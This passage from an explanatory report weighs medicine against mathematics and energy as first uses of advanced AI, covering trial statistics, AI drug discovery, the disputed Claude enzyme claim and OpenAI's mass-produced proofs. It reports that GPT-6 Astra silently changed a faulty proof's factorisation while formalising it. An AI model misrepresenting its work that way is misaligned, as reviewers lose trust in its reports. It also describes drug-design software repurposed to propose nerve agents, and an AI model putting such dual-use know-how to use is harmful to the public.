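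Better medicine would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline were about to slow by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. Anti-ageing drugs from narrow AI, or from an AGI that people kept under tight control, would therefore strengthen the case for delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such drugs are. He thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they would be more likely to rise than fall, because new weapons can spread faster than new treatments.

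Longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future, reach a different answer. Bostrom himself made their argument in 2003. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if humanity could use them for one billion, a delay of ten million years would waste only 1 per cent of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth at least a delay of that length. On this view, 36.5 million deaths a year are a terrible loss, but they can't justify even a slightly more dangerous launch. Bostrom already noted in the 2003 paper that people who hold a person-affecting view should care more about speed.

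The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they count different people. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he explained that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but had set it aside because the text was already so long. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". People can favour some delay without being longtermists, because at present death rates, a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would on balance benefit the people now alive.

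### Human trials are slow

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, joined doctors in calling Amodei's ten-year timeline for cancer impossible, according to Constantin. Pharmaceutical executives and doctors object more broadly that AI can't bypass clinical trials and regulatory approval, Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine supports this objection, since designing it took almost none of its development time.

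How long a trial lasts depends largely on how many deaths, or other events, researchers have to wait for. By the usual standards, they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Two groups of equal size then need a combined total of about

D = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

deaths, where HR is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that lowers the death rate by 10 per cent (HR = 0.9) needs about 2,800 deaths. If 20,000 people with a 2 per cent yearly risk take part, that means more than seven years. A drug that halves the death rate needs only about 65 deaths, and a trial of 2,000 such people would reach that number in a little over two years.

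Amodei's reply to the objection fits this arithmetic. He argued in 2024 that trials are slow largely because researchers have to evaluate drugs that barely work, so an AI that found much better drugs would get clear answers sooner. This is convincing for people who are already seriously ill, but much less so for ageing, because slowing a gradual process makes little difference at first. If a drug slowed ageing by a fifth, people who took it for five years would be biologically one year younger than they would otherwise have been, and by the Gompertz law their risk of death would be only about 9 per cent lower.

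Batin and colleagues propose saving time by measuring biomarkers instead of deaths, but a treatment can improve a biomarker and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often came before sudden death. In a trial that counted deaths, 63 of the 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. An AGI might find better biomarkers, but researchers would still have to run long trials to show that changing them lengthens life.

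Medicine is an awkward field for a first AGI to learn from because feedback is slow. Large randomised trials produce results that people can trust, which no one can offer for a safety assessment of a superintelligence. But these trials take years, whereas a program can check a proof in hours or days. An AGI working on ageing would make most of its decisions long before anyone knew whether its earlier ones were right.

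### Who would get the treatments

Batin and colleagues concede that people with money in rich countries have a better chance of reaching longevity escape velocity, but they hope AI will make care cheaper, as mobile phones made communication cheaper. A person who can't afford a doctor could consult a chatbot, use a phone to monitor their heart and have generic drugs delivered.

Advice is cheap to copy, so this part of the plan is plausible. New drugs can be expensive, at least while patents last. The drug combinations that turned HIV into a manageable infection arrived in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year, but millions of people in Africa had died of AIDS in the meantime.

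Escape velocity would make such a delay even more harmful. A poor country that gets an ordinary drug ten years late can still catch up. But if people in rich countries had stopped ageing, everyone who died elsewhere during those ten years would have missed centuries of life.

The usual reply is that holding medicine back would not help the poor either. Bostrom goes further and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because they tend to die sooner. His argument works only if the treatments reach them. A government or company that wanted medicine to be the first use could partly answer the objection by settling prices and licences before the drugs exist, when nobody yet knows how much money it would be giving up.

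### Competence in biology is dual use

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-design software could also be used to design poisons. The software normally penalised molecules that looked toxic. When the researchers changed it to favour them, it proposed about 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take further work.

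Making a virus takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI gives beginners that skill, in a randomised trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. The participants tried laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

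This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is weak evidence about later ones. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the much more capable models of 2026. It also tested only beginners. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a company's judgements of its own product. The trial's result and Anthropic's conclusion about uplift could both be correct, since a well-funded group can hire people who already have the laboratory skills that beginners lack.

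Developers can limit the danger by giving only approved researchers access to a system's full biological abilities, as they already do with cyberattack skills. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences. However, the consequences of a mistake would be worse than in computing, because nobody can protect human bodies as quickly as they can patch software.

A medical AGI could also do a great deal without the most dangerous knowledge. Testing combinations of existing drugs, for instance, doesn't require understanding what makes a virus spread. Gene therapy is harder to separate from that knowledge because it often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Researchers try to keep the immune system from destroying those viruses on the way, and the maker of a biological weapon would also want to know how to do that.

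## What has specialised AI achieved in medicine, and could it suffice without AGI?

Batin and colleagues expected narrow AI to contribute most to long life by finding combinations of geroprotectors (treatments meant to slow ageing), measuring ageing, and fitting treatment to the individual. If such systems, along with AlphaFold and its successors, could deliver most of the medical benefits people want, there would be much less reason to build an AGI for medicine. Specialised AI has made designing molecules much faster, but as of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

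### Ageing drugs, clocks and personal treatment

Biologists, rather than a neural network, found the most encouraging recent combination of geroprotectors. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing gave mice rapamycin, which helps prevent transplant rejection, and trametinib, a cancer drug. Rapamycin alone lengthened their lives by 15 to 20 per cent and trametinib alone by 5 to 10 per cent. Together the drugs added about 30 per cent, slightly more than expected if the two effects multiplied (1.175 × 1.075 ≈ 1.26). This fits the assumption behind the 2017 plan, but the result covers only one pair of drugs in mice.

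There is much less evidence in people. In PEARL, a randomised trial published in 2025, 114 healthy adults completed 48 weeks on a weekly dose of rapamycin or a placebo. Rapamycin had no significant effect on the main outcome, fat around the internal organs, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue. The trial tested only one drug and was far too short to show whether it extends life.

Gero, one of the start-ups that Batin and colleagues named in 2017, has used AI to look for single compounds that act on several proteins at once and so might replace a combination of drugs. Gero and Scripps Research used a neural network to choose candidates, then tested them on nematode worms. More than 70 per cent of the compounds lengthened the worms' lives, the best by 74 per cent. That success rate is high, but these worms live for only about three weeks, and many compounds that lengthen their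 lives do not do the same for mice.

Researchers have made more progress in measuring ageing. An epigenetic clock is a statistical model that estimates a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. In 2025 researchers reported clock readings for 777 participants in the DO-HEALTH trial, which had randomly assigned people aged 70 or over to different combinations of omega-3, vitamin D and exercise for three years. Omega-3 slowed three of the four clocks by the equivalent of about three to four months. The fourth showed no clear effect, and nobody knows which clock is right.

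Other models use proteins in the blood to estimate the age of individual organs. A team at Stanford estimated the ages of 11 organs in 44,498 people and found that those with the oldest-looking brains were about three times as likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. This could help doctors find people at risk, but no regulator appears to accept age estimates from any of these models as a substitute for measuring illness or deaths in a trial.

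So far, personalised treatment has worked best where doctors already know what to aim for. The company Twin Health uses data from wearable sensors to model each patient's metabolism and recommend what to eat and when to exercise. In a randomised trial of 150 people with type 2 diabetes, which the Cleveland Clinic reported in 2025, 71 per cent of those using the system had blood sugar below the diabetic range after a year while taking no drug except metformin, compared with about 2 per cent of those receiving usual care. The users also had human coaches, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from AI.

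Ageing has no measure comparable to blood sugar that an AI system could use to adjust treatment. Delphi-2M, a model that European researchers described in 2025, can estimate a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 British records and tested it on 1.9 million Danish ones. Doctors could use its forecasts to identify who needs attention, but not which anti-ageing drug would help them.

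### What AlphaFold and its successors do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain have tended to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from about 170,000 measured structures. It estimates the relative positions of the amino acids, converts them into three-dimensional coordinates, and refines the result over several rounds. It also marks the parts of the structure that are likely to be less accurate.

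AlphaFold 3 starts from a random cloud of atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It covers DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, so chemists can see how a possible drug might attach to its target, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded within Google's parent Alphabet in 2021, has since built a system called IsoDDE that also estimates how tightly the drug will bind.

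The strength of binding determines how much drug a patient needs. In the simplest case, the share of target proteins with a drug molecule attached is

C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the free drug and K is its dissociation constant, which is lower when the drug binds more tightly. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a drug with a K of 10 nanomolar occupies half of its targets, while one with a K of 1,000 nanomolar occupies only about 1 per cent. Chemists used to make and test large numbers of molecules to find a tight binder. With a good prediction, they can discard most of the weak ones before making anything.

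In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how drugs fit proteins. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* points out that nobody had independently replicated the company's results. Even perfect predictions of this kind would shorten only one part of drug discovery. Researchers would still have to find out whether blocking the target helps patients and whether the molecule causes harm elsewhere in the body.

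### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Rentosertib is the best-known test of whether AI can help both find a drug's target and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and gets steadily worse. The company's AI identified the protein TNIK as a promising target. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the AI then generated molecules that could form a chemical bond with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket beside it.

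In a phase 2a trial in China, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Most patients tolerated the drug, though some had liver problems or diarrhoea.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The result would be remarkable if it held up, because the approved drugs only slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

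But each group had only about 18 patients, and the published margins of error are wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining them gives a difference of 119 mL, with a plausible range of roughly −10 to 250 mL, so chance could just about explain the result. The 60 mg dose was also one of three that the researchers tried. Other early trials in this disease have looked just as good. *ERS Congress 2025* describes a trial of buloxibutid, a drug that did not come from AI, in which lung capacity rose by 23 mL over 36 weeks and fell by 114 mL in the comparison group. Rentosertib needs a larger and longer trial, but the planned American study, with 60 patients for up to 12 weeks, would be no larger or longer than the completed one.

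Isomorphic Labs has better-known technology and excellent predictions, but after five years of work it has no results in patients. Hassabis had promised trials by the end of 2025, then said in January 2026 that they would start by the end of that year, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported. In August several of its drugs were in the safety studies that companies must complete before testing a drug in people. On 17 November, when it announced $5 billion in new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) cited "positive preclinical results" and said its first programmes were still on their way to trials. A year's delay is normal in this industry and doesn't show that the drugs are bad.

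Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group and elsewhere tallied the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to 2023. The trade association BIO's analysis of 12,728 outcomes for drugs in general between 2011 and 2020 provides a comparison. The FDA's guide for patients gives rougher figures.

| Share that succeeds | FDA guide | BIO, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 (safety and dose) | about 70% | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
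| Phase 2 (first signs of benefit) | about 33% | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 (large comparison) | 25–30% | 58% | too few to say |
| Regulator's review | not given | 91% | too few to say |

The AI-discovered drugs did well in phase 1, which suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body. In phase 2, where most drugs turn out not to work, 4 out of 10 succeeded, but 10 drugs are too few to tell whether that differs from the usual rate. On BIO's figures, about 8 in 100 drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI raised the phase 1 success rate to 88 per cent and changed nothing else, about 13 would. That would be valuable, but about 87 would still fail, many because researchers had chosen the wrong target.

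People also disagree about which drugs count as discovered by AI. Zasocitinib, a treatment for psoriasis, may be the first to win approval, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. But Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with conventional physics-based simulations, so approval would be only partly a success for AI.

### General models as users of specialised ones

Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but different from what his company was attempting. He wants general AI agents to work alongside scientists throughout a project, taking over analysis and coordination.

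Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how this could work. Researchers asked two Claude models to design small proteins that attach to 15 targets. Claude decided where on each target to aim, ran publicly available specialist models to generate and rank designs, and chose up to 30 per target in each run. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Success rates ranged from 23 to 35 per cent depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent.

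The laboratory results are fairly trustworthy because outsiders produced them. The comparison with human designers is weaker, because most of the targets are standard ones that the field has studied for years, and Claude had detailed instructions and up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips for each of the larger runs. Specialist software can also do very well without a general model. BindCraft, an automated design program that academics published in 2025, had success rates of 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target. The two are hard to compare because their targets differed, but this step clearly does not require an AGI.

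General models also depend on good tools. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database, and even the strongest made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. When the researchers gave the agents a dedicated program, their accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic claimed, more ambitiously, that Claude had made a discovery in basic biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, so a similar system could be very useful.

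The scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to look for interesting new ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. They picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, the enzyme's gene sat beside a series of short repeated sequences and the gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need weeks or months for such a search.

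A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. They had not published their work but had shared drafts and key findings with Claude while using it to write code and edit manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

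Mestre has a strong case that he discovered the systems first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that the two had been discussing them for years, and journalists saw records of the research. Anthropic had already acknowledged that the enzyme itself was known, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The company claimed credit for recognising the repeats and the extra protein, but Mestre says his group had identified these more than a year earlier.

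It is much harder to establish whether Claude found them independently. Mestre was struck that Claude had turned to the same data from a 2022 experiment that his group had used. But those data were public, and a Stanford team had separately described a comparable system, so researchers could plausibly reach the same result independently. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence. Anthropic could help settle this by letting outsiders inspect its prompts and the agents' records. A better test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything.

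The finding is also less advanced than the publicity suggested. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and outside scientists said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's laboratory experiments. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude, so a general model was not needed to find them, though it may have made the search much quicker.

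### Could medicine do without AGI?

Four researchers have proposed ways to get most of the benefits of AI without building an autonomous AGI, and each would leave out something different.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, favours AI systems that are expert in a single domain, such as protein folding or one type of cancer, over general ones. People can list the situations a specialised system will face and test it on them, which they can't do for a general one. Specialisation makes accidents less likely but does little to prevent misuse, since the drug-design software that proposed nerve agents in 2022 was also specialised.

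Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that generality doesn't have to come from a single agent. He described a large collection of AI services. Each would do a limited task within a fixed budget of time and computing power, hand over the result and stop. One might predict a protein's structure while others planned how to make a drug or checked it for toxicity. Some would build new services when people needed them. Together they could do whatever an AGI could, but none of them would pursue a long-term goal.

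Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. In a 2025 essay he called for "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. AlphaFold has high intelligence but lacks generality and autonomy. An assistant that can discuss any branch of medicine but does nothing without instructions lacks only autonomy.

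Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, would leave out goals. His proposed Scientist AI would be general, but it would only explain and predict. It would form many theories about the world, work out how likely each is given the evidence, and combine their predictions:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two theories explain why a drug failed. The first has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90 per cent chance that a higher dose would work. The second has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 10 per cent chance. The system would give the higher dose a 66 per cent chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). It could also report that testing the higher dose would be informative, because the two theories predict different results. People would decide whether to run the experiment.

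Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match an ordinary general model in medical research. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action, so its safety would still depend on how they used it.

The main reply to all four is that medical research is difficult mostly because someone has to connect its parts. A scientist might notice an odd side effect in patients, relate it to a gene, think of an experiment and recognise that the result matters for a different disease. Narrow tools won't do this unless somebody links them. Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested Claude's proteins, gives that work to general models. In its plan, a general model interprets the scientific goal, specialist models design the molecules, and an automated laboratory tests them and returns the data. Gwern Branwen argued in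 2016 that an AI which chooses its own experiments will learn faster than one that waits for people to choose, so competition will favour agents.

This is persuasive about generality but much less so about autonomy. Branwen's argument is strongest in software, where an agent can run thousands of experiments a day and would lose a lot of time waiting for approval. In biology each round of laboratory tests takes weeks, so a person can spend a day reviewing a batch of proposed experiments and barely slow the project down. In the enzyme search nobody could have approved every step of 950 agents, but a biologist could easily have reviewed the 20 candidates they selected. Medicine may therefore lose less than most fields by keeping people in charge of decisions.

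Yampolskiy's version gives up the most, because human scientists would have to make all the connections between his domain experts' work. Drexler's, Aguirre's and Bengio's versions could each allow some general reasoning. General models available in 2026 can already operate specialist tools, and people who regard those models as AGI would say that medicine already uses it. For everyone else, the case for a more capable and autonomous system depends on whether it would be much better at choosing targets, because specialised AI has shown the least improvement there. No trial has yet tested whether it would be.

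### Groundwork that would help either way

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory-measured structures that scientists began in 1971. Other parts of biology have nothing as complete or consistent. Human genetics is a good place to invest, because a 2024 study in *Nature* found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. More of this evidence would help a person, a narrow program or an AGI choose better targets. Luebbert's experiment suggests that databases also need simple, reliable programs for retrieving their data.

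Automated laboratories would help because computers can now design far more than people can test. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used specialised models to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, considers computing a smaller obstacle to treatments based on such viruses than making and testing the designs. As genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers must test rises much faster than the cost of modelling. Like companies that make DNA, automated laboratories would need to screen their orders.

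Testing a biomarker of ageing, such as an ageing clock, requires long trials that record both its readings and deaths. Suppose a drug reduces deaths by a fifth. If people with the same clock reading have the same risk of death whether they took the drug or the placebo, the clock has captured the drug's effect. If those who took the drug still do better, the drug works partly in a way the clock doesn't measure. Researchers running large trials now could freeze blood samples from every participant at little extra cost, then use them to test clocks developed later against the recorded deaths.

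## Should it first be applied to mathematics, physics and energy?

Hassabis had more than medicine in mind when he told his Stanford audience that he would solve intelligence first and then use it on "everything else". He has long described AGI as the ultimate tool for science. He would start with what he calls root node problems, whose solutions make many new lines of research possible. Protein structure was one, and he has also named nuclear fusion and materials that carry electricity without resistance at room temperature.

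The argument for starting with root problems is that one answer can serve many purposes. A new drug usually helps people with one disease, while cheap energy would lower the cost of fertiliser, steel, clean water and computing. Often nobody can predict what those purposes will be. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory. In 1977 three computer scientists used it to create a method of encryption that banks and armies came to rely on. But such uses can take decades to appear, so a basic result may do little good during the months when an early AGI is scarce.

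### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematics is so easy to check because a program can do most of the checking. In Lean, the language of the formal Riemann proof, a person or an AI model writes commands that build a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from Lean's rules, the definitions and earlier results. A bug in the commands can't normally let a false proof through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

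*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends further checks when a proof's author may be trying to cheat, including when the proof is AI-generated and unreviewed. Users can list every assumption behind a theorem, which exposes any step that the author skipped. For the strictest check, a person writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in a sealed environment, rechecks it, and confirms that it proves that statement.

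Someone still has to state the theorem correctly. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Anyone who forgets this can "prove" that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every n, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. An expert can catch such a mistake in a short statement. Mistakes are much harder to catch in recent research, where one statement may depend on dozens of specialised definitions that an AI model also wrote.

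A valid formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. The model silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result because the theorem was true, even though the original argument for it was wrong.

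They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, answering one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. One step bounds the solution of a simpler equation, written N⁻¹F, in terms of its input F:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

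Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F and its derivatives up to order m reach, and C and K don't depend on F. The Lean version needs control of one more derivative, so it proves less than the paper claims.

Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that most translations are bad. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, suggests making comparison easier by matching each definition and step in the formal proof to one in a detailed written version.

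### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 per cent of the families as claimed full solutions and another 27 per cent as special cases. The claimed full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems posed.

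In August OpenAI had published ten results and formalised all of them in Lean (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). This time it had formalised 300 main results, or about 42 per cent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). The company also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

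Outside mathematicians have since reached mixed verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier releases did. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

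A proof can be correct and still teach people very little. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians reward solved problems as a proxy for new understanding, and that OpenAI exploited this. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians that advises AI companies had asked them to disclose their prompts. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs.

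OpenAI was more careful with its next results, on 26 October. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Inc. Russia reported that three specialists, including two who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are coordinating the checks, and that OpenAI has published both the argument and a Lean version. Another is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept this proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

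Most physicists already assume that Yang–Mills theory is sound, because its predictions match experiments. New physics needs new experiments. If an AGI proposed a theory of quantum gravity, a proof assistant such as Lean could check that the mathematics was consistent, but not that the theory was true. The most direct test would need energies about 10¹⁵ times higher than the Large Hadron Collider reaches, so physicists would have to look for indirect evidence.

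### Would more theorems make anyone safer?

Yudkowsky doubted that proving theorems could save the world, and none of the results of 2026 has shown that a large neural network is safe.

The best answer to this objection is that a computer program is also a mathematical object, so people can prove things about it. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. At that rate, ten million lines, fewer than a modern web browser contains, would take about 23,000 person-years. Very little software has such a proof, mainly because producing one takes so much work.

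The length of the formal Riemann proof suggests that writing formal proofs is no longer the obstacle it was. An early AGI could rewrite the software that hospitals and power grids depend on and prove that the new version is free of whole classes of flaws. This would ease the shortage of people to fix flaws one at a time, though owners would still have to install the new software.

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that people run powerful AI-designed systems only if each comes with a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. This works best for narrow requirements, such as "this program never reads another user's files". Nobody knows how to write "this system will not harm people" in Lean. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers showed that attackers could extract secrets by timing how a processor runs a program, and a proof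 about the program's logic usually doesn't cover timing.

Mathematics does well on most of the four tests. Models can already do the work, whether or not anyone calls them AGI, and a false proof does little direct harm. A correct proof could do more harm, for example by showing a fast way to break lattice cryptography, which is the basis of several new encryption standards and was among the subjects of OpenAI's August results. Such a method would help thieves and spies long before everyone could replace the encryption. If Yudkowsky is right that the methods behind the Riemann proof carry over to AI research, training a system on mathematics could also speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

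Anyone can use a published theorem for free, but the company that announces it gets most of the early reward. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, while mathematicians are doing much of the checking. Some mathematicians also complain that the company takes credit for other people's ideas. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used earlier work without properly citing it.

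### The Genesis Mission

The largest public attempt to make science one of the first uses of advanced AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The US Department of Energy leads it and plans to connect its 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data to AI models. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require growth of about 7 per cent a year.

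In February 2026 the US Department of Energy published 26 challenges, ten of them nuclear. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* lists targets such as building nuclear plants in half the time, cutting their operating costs by more than 50 per cent, and deciding up to 100 times faster whether a new power plant can connect to the grid. Others cover fusion, critical minerals and automated laboratories. By December there were 33 challenges and 300 teams, according to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*.

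The order required a security plan by the end of March and a first demonstration of the platform by the middle of the year (FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The demonstration, a pre-recorded video shown in July, disappointed some of the audience. The department also announced 278 awards, mostly to small teams in a first phase (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). In the autumn it gave $159 million to 12 larger projects (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*).

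After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing power and access to models. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that it was still "limited by funding" (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both houses of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The mission had a platform, about 70 partner organisations and hundreds of datasets that AI systems can now use. These are useful preparations but not scientific results, and one year is too short to judge a ten-year programme by its discoveries.

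### From a fusion design to a power station

One of the autumn awards will help Commonwealth Fusion Systems build a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of its demonstration fusion device. Fusion joins two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, releasing energy and a neutron. The device is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the fuel at more than 100 million degrees.

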